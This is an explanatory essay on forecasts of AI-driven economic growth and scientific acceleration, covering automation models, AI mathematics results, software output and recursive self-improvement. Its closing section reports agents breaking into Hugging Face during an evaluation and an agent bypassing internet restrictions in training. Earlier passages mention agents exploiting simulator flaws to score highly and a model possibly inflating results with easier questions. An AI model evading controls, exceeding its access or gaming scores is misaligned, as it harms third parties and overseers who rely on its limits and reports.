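Software is about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 0.9%. If σ is 0.5, the value used in Charles Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, it would raise GDP by 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider a much larger change, in which AI does half of all paid human work, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. GDP would then rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, but more than triple if σ is 0.75.

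These results are startling partly because the calculation leaves out so much. Infinitely productive thinking would presumably lead to better robots, which would take over some of the physical work that the calculation holds fixed. Jones and Tonetti treat the calculation as preliminary. Their full model includes a feedback loop in which better machines automate more tasks, automation raises output, and higher output funds more research into better machines.

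Jones and Tonetti fit this model to US data, mostly for private business from 1950 to 2023. The share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to 81%. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did, a rate that halves the human share every 40 years. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

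No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the lead of machines over people in private business shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They simulate two futures and label their numbers preliminary. The newer figures are from Charles Jones's slides.

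| Assumption | Growth per year, March 2026 paper | Growth per year, May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Automation continues as in the past | 2.0% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 2.0% at the start, then 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0% |
| Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry | 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 | 4.7%, then 7.3% and 13.0% |

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), by a critic who heard Jones speak, dates the 13% to 2040 and reports that the newer model uses a σ of 0.2.

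Growth is super-exponential in both futures, because its rate keeps rising for decades. In the first, the rate rises by half a percentage point in about 50 years, too slowly to detect in five. In the second, growth around 2030 is three to four times the 2% a year that the United States has averaged since the nineteenth century. If machines can eventually do every task, income in the second future becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No economy can have infinite income, so the model stops making sense by then. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve.

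The second future is meant as an extreme, and growth in it starts at more than double the historical rate. If growth is still close to 2%, the economy isn't on that path yet.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) applies the argument to research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that large gains have to wait until the vast majority of such weak links are gone. His example of the delay is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a 2005 desert race run by the US military's research agency. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

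### How quickly the slow share could shrink

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links. That explains their disagreement over the infinite-software calculation, but an optimist can accept that bottlenecks are strong and still expect explosive growth. In the model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. The formula for steps in sequence shows how: a fixed slow share sets a ceiling, but the ceiling doubles whenever the slow share halves, so growth can continue as long as the share keeps halving.

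Jones and Tonetti agree that this can happen. In their model, growth can explode once the feedback between automation and new ideas exceeds a threshold of 1. They estimate this feedback at 0.95 if past trends continue and 2.06 if all machines improve as they have in the computer industry. The first estimate is so close to 1 that their data can't settle whether growth would eventually explode. But whether the feedback is slightly above or below 1 hardly affects the next few decades, because growth accelerates very slowly near the threshold.

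So the date of any explosion depends mainly on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formulas give a rough estimate of the speed required. When labour's and capital's shares of income are stable, automation adds 1/(1 − σ) times the automation rate to annual growth. With σ at 0.3 and the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, it adds about 2.4 percentage points. For the economy to grow by 30% a year, machines would have to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate. The share of tasks done by humans would then halve in less than four years instead of 40.

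Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, assuming that general-purpose robots arrive around 2030. Charles Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. Energy and other physical limits would then mostly replace human labour as the weak links.

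For the values that Jones and Tonetti test, the formula doesn't support the critic's further claim that the model's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low σ. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 less than doubles what automation adds to growth, whereas raising the automation rate tenfold multiplies it by ten. This helps the critic's larger argument, because general-purpose robots would change the automation rate.

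Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they capture almost none of the effect of language models. As evidence of a faster rate, Bayesian Investor cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks how long a task AI can complete. That length has risen very quickly, but METR mostly measures work done on a computer. To extend the trend to wiring and nursing, the critic relies on a few experiments in which robots learned delicate handling. These show that robots can learn dexterity, but not that factories could produce enough capable robots by 2030. The historical trend is therefore a poor guide to software but a better one to physical work. The critic's 30% is also for 2040, nine years after a five-year forecast would end.

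A more important assumption for science in Jones and Tonetti's model is that research and the rest of the economy share a single automation process, so AI can't automate research first. Someone who expects it to do so should expect ideas to arrive sooner than in the model, but not necessarily products, since "Ideas will continue to face barriers to implementation", in the words of the subtitle of EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

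### What this means for a single field

Economy-wide models can't forecast the number of new materials or medicines. Materials research is a tiny part of GDP, so, as with software, even explosive growth in it could leave economic growth almost unchanged at first. If AI brought a tenfold rise in new compounds, the economy might still grow by only 2% in 2031, and the rise wouldn't show that the whole economy was about to take off. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, in which AI must first get past the slow tasks within each field, and then the fields that advance slowly hold back the average.

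Unlike a whole economy, a single field can also expand by drawing people, money and equipment from elsewhere, as it could if investors wanted ten times as many materials laboratories. But a field may depend on tests that take a fixed time, whereas economy-wide models assume that more labour or machinery can speed up any task. We can learn little about either effect from an estimate of σ based on decades of US business data.

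Benjamin Jones would apply his model to a field by listing its research tasks, comparing what AI and people achieve per dollar at each, and varying the inputs experimentally to estimate θ. His example is PaperBench, a test that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. A version for materials science would need furnaces as well as computers. He expects the results to vary a lot between fields. Superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics enormously because nearly all of the work is thinking, but experiments are a large part of particle physics and drug development.

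Within a field, the speed-up also depends on whether one counts discoveries or products. Suppose a hypothetical material takes ten years to reach the market: two to choose the compound, five to make and test it, and three to scale up production and satisfy buyers. If AI makes the first step instantaneous and automated laboratories do the second ten times faster, a confirmed discovery takes half a year instead of seven, a 14-fold speed-up. The product takes three and a half years instead of ten, about a 2.9-fold speed-up. If the last step still took three years, no improvement in the first two could raise the product's speed-up above about 3.3-fold.

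## The case that desk research will speed up first and products much later

Some forecasters expect AI to transform desk research within a few years, but expect much less change by 2030 in anything that needs a laboratory, a factory or regulatory approval. *AI in 2030* gives the fullest version of this view. Google DeepMind commissioned the report from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power, data and money behind AI.

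### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch starts with the computing power used to train the largest AI models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much as training the largest did at the time of Epoch's report, and Epoch finds no compelling reason to expect money, chips, data or electricity to run out first. Once AI begins to improve on a test, it usually keeps improving as computing power grows, so Epoch extends the trends on existing tests to 2030. It expects that by then AI will write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn sketched proofs into formal ones, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures in biology.

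Epoch therefore predicts more software, more mathematical results, more early-stage molecular biology and better methods in fields such as weather forecasting. It expects the physical parts of research to advance proportionally less than the digital parts. It also doubts that AI will have contributed to drugs on the market by 2030, because trials take so long.

Epoch describes the digital half of its forecast as a minimum, and that half has already turned out to be too cautious. AI systems have since proved substantial new theorems without help, which Epoch had given as an example of a task where extra computing power had not yet helped much.

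The claim that products will come much later is based on how long approval takes today and on institutional decisions that Epoch calls hard to predict. Epoch also says that abundant digital research would give people strong incentives and more resources to get past the physical bottlenecks, but its forecast excludes those efforts. Someone could therefore accept Epoch's forecast for 2030 and still expect products to speed up soon afterwards.

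### Which stages of research AI helps

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, explain the unevenness by dividing research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. Their model of progress is:

Ȧ = ω · A · S, where ω = α · β · γ · δ

A is the stock of knowledge, Ȧ is the rate at which it grows, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. The four Greek letters on the right stand for productivity at the four stages, in order.

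Dividing both sides by A gives the same accounting that Bloom and colleagues used. If AI doubled ω once, knowledge would grow twice as fast from then on, but the growth rate would not keep rising. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately consider only this kind of change. They say that explosive growth is trivial to produce in a model of searching through combinations, and they would call even a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

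Because the four terms multiply, a tenfold improvement at one stage raises the overall result tenfold, as long as the other stages don't get worse. This is more optimistic than Benjamin Jones's model, in which the weakest tasks limit overall progress. The equation alone therefore doesn't predict a delay. The case for a delay rests on what Agrawal and colleagues say about the individual stages, and on bottlenecks such as experiments and clinical trials.

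Agrawal and colleagues find that AI has so far helped most with design and less with choosing questions. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' shapes and so lets scientists discard many poor designs before testing any. AI also helps more in fields with plenty of data, such as much of biology, than in physics, where scientists lack anomalies (observations that existing theory can't explain). Agrawal and colleagues assume that for about ten years AI will struggle to match human judgment, which includes weighing conflicting aims and guessing at causes from little data. The powerful AI Amodei describes would have that judgment, so the two forecasts are partly about the effects of different machines.

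In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that as the cost of a new hypothesis approaches zero, hypotheses will pile up waiting for laboratory tests unless somebody invests heavily in testing. They discuss two ways to reduce this backlog. Mining old data can reveal that two things occur together but usually can't establish that one causes the other. Simulation lets a scientist change one thing and watch the result, but only in a rough copy of the real process, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score highly without solving the real problem. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore use simulations to filter ideas before an experiment rather than to replace it. They expect the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

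### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Pure mathematics should then be the first field to speed up, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) traces a surge in mathematical research by AI over one year. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, working alone, solved four open problems in a study of 700 left by Paul Erdős. In May, an OpenAI model disproved his conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument, and many consider it worthy of a top journal. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once. Most of the figures below come from Liu, and the share of results with a Lean proof comes from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores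 y cuestionamientos* (2026).

| OpenAI's October 2026 release | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Groups of related results | 372 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | About 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn within days | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised within days | 14 |

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error caused all three withdrawals by invalidating an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. An error that humans miss can spread this way when an AI system builds on its own unchecked results.

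Mathematicians disagree about the rest. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

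The most systematic outside check covers only 11 of the manuscripts, each of which claims to solve a central problem in its area. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents OSVerify, an AI tool that searches proofs for mistakes. It found a mathematical mistake in each one, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. Liu helped build the tool, and 11 prominent results are not a random sample, but the outcome fits Sutherland's expectation. Many of the results are probably true even where the first written proof is wrong.

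A Lean proof is much stronger evidence. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or an AI system has to check that the statement says what the mathematicians meant, which is hard. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated statements from 50 papers by hand and reviewed them, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In a separate collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors have merged 511 corrections of the same type. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, from September, had a related problem. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

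Even correct proofs can be hard to build on. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared them with Lean's main human-written library. A mathematician who needs the same step many times usually proves it once and reuses it. The human library achieves 73% of the shortening possible through such reuse, and OpenAI's proofs achieve 31%. The gap is narrower, at 86% against 55%, for proofs that don't use Lean's automated tools. Reusable steps matter to a forecast of accelerating discovery because they are one way that existing results make new ones easier to find.

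OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If an expert took a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14 years of work. Even in mathematics, which has no laboratories, checking and understanding results have become the bottlenecks.

Still, this is a large increase in confirmed discoveries as well as in predictions. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 of those results came with a Lean proof. The rise from four solved problems in February to over 100 in October is the closest any field of science has come to super-exponential growth so far. But the two numbers come from different companies working on different problems, so they can't establish the shape of a growth curve. OpenAI also hasn't published the thousands of problems its model failed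 to solve, though Sutherland has asked it to. Several mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of its own questions, because they seem too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. If they are right, AI has started to choose research questions, the stage that Agrawal and colleagues expected it to help with least. But a model that chooses its own questions can also raise its count by choosing easier ones.

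In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made a bigger claim, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Liu reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. If the proof holds up, it would be a historic discovery that hardly anyone could yet explain.

### Software, where products need no laboratory

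Software is a better test of product creation than mathematics because people can use the result. Most software needs neither experiments nor regulatory approval, so it also tests whether those alone explain why products are slow to arrive. If AI speeds up the writing of code, new products should follow within months.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. MIT Sloan described the research in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

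The formula for steps done in sequence gives one possible, rough explanation of those numbers. If 180% more activity means programmers code 2.8 times as fast, and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, then coding took up about 36% of the time behind a release. The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. But activity is a poor measure of speed, because AI can also make programmers write more code for the same product.

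Downloads depend on people wanting another program, and AI coding tools don't supply that demand. If total downloads stayed flat while releases rose by 30%, the average release would get 23% fewer downloads. This could happen because new products compete for the same users, or because the extra releases are less useful than the old ones.

Download counts also miss some of the benefit of AI-written software. A biologist who gets AI to write a program for one experiment may save weeks without releasing anything, and a company's internal tools never reach a public download page. New software can also take time to find users. The result is therefore weak evidence about the total value of AI-written software, but good evidence against using lines of code to forecast products. It also adds to Epoch's argument by showing that even a wholly digital product can lag far behind the work that goes into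 it.

### What counts as a discovery by AI

Counting discoveries by AI requires deciding how much of each discovery the AI made. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

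Both accounts can be true, because "helped to discover" leaves room for four years of earlier human work, but they imply very different speed-ups. If Claude's part took a month and would have taken the scientists a year (both durations are invented), research went 12 times faster during that part. The whole project, however, went from five years to four years and one month, a speed-up of about 1.2. A forecaster needs the whole-project figure, which depends on when people would have made the discovery without AI, and nobody can observe that directly.

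Similar disputes have followed AI mathematics since 2025. Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI denies the accusation.

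Finding a forgotten solution is still useful, and human scientists also build on one another's work, but a forecast risks counting the same progress twice. If AI finishes 100 projects that people had nearly completed, the number of discoveries jumps that year and may fall back once such projects run out. A rise from new lines of research could last much longer.

### More papers, and perhaps less progress

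*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Much of that gap could exist because productive, well-funded scientists adopt new tools first.

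In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of language models. Drawing on 2.1 million preprints, they identified scientists who had started to write with AI and found that their output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. These gains are large, but they are far below the fivefold increase that "25 years in five" requires, and they are gains in papers rather than discoveries.

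The extra papers put pressure on peer review. Complex, polished writing used to be a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found the reverse among papers written with AI, so reviewers have lost a quick way to spot weak papers just as more of them arrive. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites estimates that AI-assisted writing appeared in up to 22% of computer science papers and about 9% of mathematics papers by September 2024.

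Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with a 5% narrower range of topics across science, because work moved towards areas that already had plenty of data. Agrawal and colleagues' model would predict this shift, since AI helps most where data are abundant. The contraction is small compared with a tripling of papers, but it would matter more if the lost topics were the ones that lead to new methods, because Amodei's argument depends on those methods.

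The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They point out that the number of papers has grown enormously for decades without a matching rise in progress, and conclude that a shortage of papers isn't what holds science back. Producing papers faster would then be like adding lanes to a road that leads to a tollbooth. They also worry that AI could entrench weak theories. Ancient astronomers kept their Earth-centred model accurate by adding more circles to each planet's path, and an AI system could have kept adding them indefinitely without anybody learning that the Earth goes round the Sun. Many scientists who use machine learning also make mistakes that exaggerate their results, which Narayanan and Kapoor have documented in hundreds of papers.

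Their argument is stronger as an objection to using the number of papers as evidence of acceleration than as a forecast that science will slow down, because AI can also help check results. OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed, and Lean can check proofs that no referee has time to read. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that scientists who write with AI cite more varied work, including newer and less-cited papers, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that AI narrows research. But most sciences have nothing like Lean. An AI reviewer can notice that a biology paper used the wrong statistical test, but somebody has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the result is true.

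## Whether AI progress speeds itself up enough

Growth keeps accelerating only if the results of research speed up further research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. An equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 shows how strong this feedback has to be.

### The threshold

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. In models of AI research, A usually means the efficiency of algorithms.
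- R is research input, such as the work of people and AI systems.
- δ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, twice the research produces discoveries twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort duplicates other work.
- φ, as in Benjamin Jones's model, is above zero if existing knowledge makes discoveries easier and below zero if it makes them harder.

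Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ R^λ A^(φ−1). If R stays fixed and φ is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates. As in Forethought's model, the rate can keep rising only if the growth of R also speeds up.

AI could make that happen by turning knowledge into research input. Suppose R is proportional to A^θ, so that doubling A doubles R when θ is 1. For any θ, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λθ+φ−1), so it rises as A grows only if λθ + φ > 1.

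Take invented values of 0.8 for λ and 0.4 for φ, and let knowledge start at 1 and grow at a continuous rate of 20% a year:

| | Weak loop (θ = 0.5) | Strong loop (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| λθ + φ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Growth rate after five years | 17% | 25% |
| Knowledge after five years | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Time taken by the first doubling | 3.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Time taken by the second doubling | 4.3 years | 2.8 years |

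Growth slows with the weak loop and accelerates with the strong one, but after five years the two cases are only about 20% apart. In the strong case, knowledge becomes infinite after 25 years.

The equation produces an infinity because it treats improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that each turn of a feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. An AI system might improve the software around itself in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord proves that, however much each turn adds, growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Growth can still be super-exponential without becoming infinite.

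Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink that far. If they reach a minimum and each generation still improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles into a faster but steady exponential, and later levels off. Super-exponential growth would then occur only during the transition from the speed of human research to the speed of machine research. The generation time also limits how many generations can be completed by the end of 2031. Five years is long enough for ten generations of six months each, but too short for one that takes a decade.

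### AI improving AI, and science improving science

The equation describes two feedback loops that people often conflate: AI helping to build better AI, and scientific discoveries making later ones easier. AI that improves itself would help the rest of science, but it could also advance much faster than the rest of science does.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Their condition for runaway progress in algorithms depends only on the narrow ones, so an AI system could keep getting better at designing AI without improving much at anything else. They too expect the fastest progress where results are easy to check, though breakthroughs in computational chemistry might also enable new materials while progress in messier fields remains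 slow.

If algorithms double in efficiency every six months, they improve about a thousandfold in five years. But if a battery laboratory's ageing test takes two years, and each test depends on the result of the last, the laboratory can finish only two tests in that time. Better algorithms wouldn't change that unless they helped researchers find a reliable shorter test.

Bottlenecks can also stop the AI loop itself. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use the same amount of computing. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles, and then progress stalls until AI improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also expect some kinds of improvement to reach their limits quickly. For example, software that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can at most double it.

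### How strong the AI loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Their condition is:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and AI research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive, which is roughly the gain needed to reach the next point.

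Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, one point of progress leads to about 0.6 of a point more, which leads to about 0.35, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. The loop multiplies the progress that comes from adding people and chips, so progress still depends on adding them.

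Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research output also rises by less than the speed-up in human tasks, because research needs computing as well as labour. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last ten of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 15%, right at the threshold.

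The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold rise. Putting that into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%:

| Assumed gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Threshold of 15% | Threshold of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (bottom of METR's survey of technical workers) | 2% | Not met | Not met |
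| Twofold (top of METR's survey) | 4% | Not met | Not met |
| Fourfold (Anthropic staff) | 9% | Not met | Met |

The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself in 2025 and early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of capability on research to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

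In practice, the number of chips has kept growing. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, so AI progress can accelerate even if algorithms alone fall short of the threshold. But this dependence on chips could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. AI research, like laboratory science, is limited by how many experiments it can run, and those experiments need chips. Many improvements to algorithms have also worked best in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until a company had enough chips to use them.

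### What AI companies report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This is a very fast rise, but it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% once took 26% of the time and Claude now did it instantly, the formula for steps in sequence would give a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be smaller if Claude leads the easier projects, or larger if it also helps with projects that people lead.

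If AI were already making AI research much faster, capabilities should improve faster too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The pace seems to have nearly doubled once and then held steady, though models released in September can't reflect much of the work that Claude led in August.

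A steady gain of 14 points a year on Epoch's index can count as linear or exponential growth, depending on the scale, but it isn't super-exponential on either. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of Epoch's index, so steady gains in points are exponential growth by their measure.

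OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

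Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge other answers too harshly. Still, the results suggest that the agents lacked judgment more than engineering skill.

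Anthropic's tests suggest some progress on judgment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But making one good decision is easier than running a whole project, where mistakes can accumulate.

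### Whether breakthroughs use up the next ideas

Even a strong feedback loop could weaken if each breakthrough made the next one harder. An October 2026 study by Lu and colleagues found that the number of ideas in use rose and then fell after each AI breakthrough. They attribute the decline to researchers crowding into the winning approach. In their data, 54% of computer scientists' moves between fields were into AI. A measure of how much papers concentrate on popular keywords (0 means perfectly even) stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025.

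Using data from 1990 to 2025, they counted a noun as an established idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that test. They then modeled the number of living ideas with an S-shaped curve that declines at the end, fitting it separately to the years before AlexNet, between AlexNet and the Transformer, and after the Transformer.

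The evidence for faster exhaustion is weaker than the millions of papers suggest. Each curve has six adjustable parameters, and the period between AlexNet and the Transformer has only about six yearly counts, so a curve could fit almost any rise and fall. A noun counts as a new idea only if it recurs the following year. The data end in December 2025, so nouns that first appeared in 2025 could not count, which could make the end of the curve bend downwards. Lu and colleagues didn't fit a separate curve for language models.

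Epoch's index also sped up in 2024, several years after the field began to concentrate on the Transformer. Concentrating on one design may have helped researchers improve it quickly, even if it left them with fewer alternatives for later. If so, φ in the growth equation depends on how varied the research is. Automated research could then make exhaustion worse, since a million copies of one model may all pursue the same ideas. It could also help if companies assigned some copies to unfashionable ideas.

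### A chain reaction of discovery

*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) proposes deliberately building the feedback loop for science as a whole. Laboratories would share machine-readable records of all their experiments, including failures. AI would combine results from different fields into new hypotheses and send each one to a laboratory that could test it. The results would prompt further experiments elsewhere, which Ding calls a chain reaction.

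Ding illustrates this with an invented case. A battery laboratory rejects a molecule because not enough of it dissolves. Another laboratory needs a molecule to carry electrons in a glucose sensor, where a lower concentration is enough. AI connects the two records, and tests on the sensor then reveal why similar battery molecules break down. The battery laboratory uses that finding to design better molecules, so a failed experiment leads to two new lines of research.

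Some evidence suggests that failed experiments are useful training data. In one study that Ding cites, a model trained on old records of materials synthesis, including failures, recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that people chose. That is about 14% more successful experiments from the same number of attempts, but it is a one-off improvement, far short of progress that keeps speeding itself up.

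For a chain to grow, each confirmed result must lead on average to more than one other. If each led to 1.2 and every round took six months, one result would lead to about six in the tenth round, five years later. At 0.8, the chain would usually die out. Growth would be exponential at a constant rate, and super-exponential only if the number of follow-on results rose or the rounds got shorter. Ding doesn't say when chains would continue or stop, and gives no growth rate. Nobody has yet built the proposed network.

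Ding acknowledges the physical limits and, like Tomašev and colleagues, expects testing to become the bottleneck as AI makes hypotheses easy to generate. Computer screening could also introduce errors. If the network recorded a candidate's low computer score as a failure, later models might keep rejecting that candidate even though nobody had tested it. Ding would therefore use experimental results to correct the screening software, and would test some candidates without screening them first.

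Laboratories have little reason to publish records of their failures, and somebody has to pay to check surprising results before others rely on them. Ding suggests paying laboratories when their records prove useful and checking only results that an important experiment depends on, but doesn't settle how projects would share the cost.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

Companies can also choose to slow the loop in which AI speeds up its own progress. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

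A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company was pausing all other training of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October.

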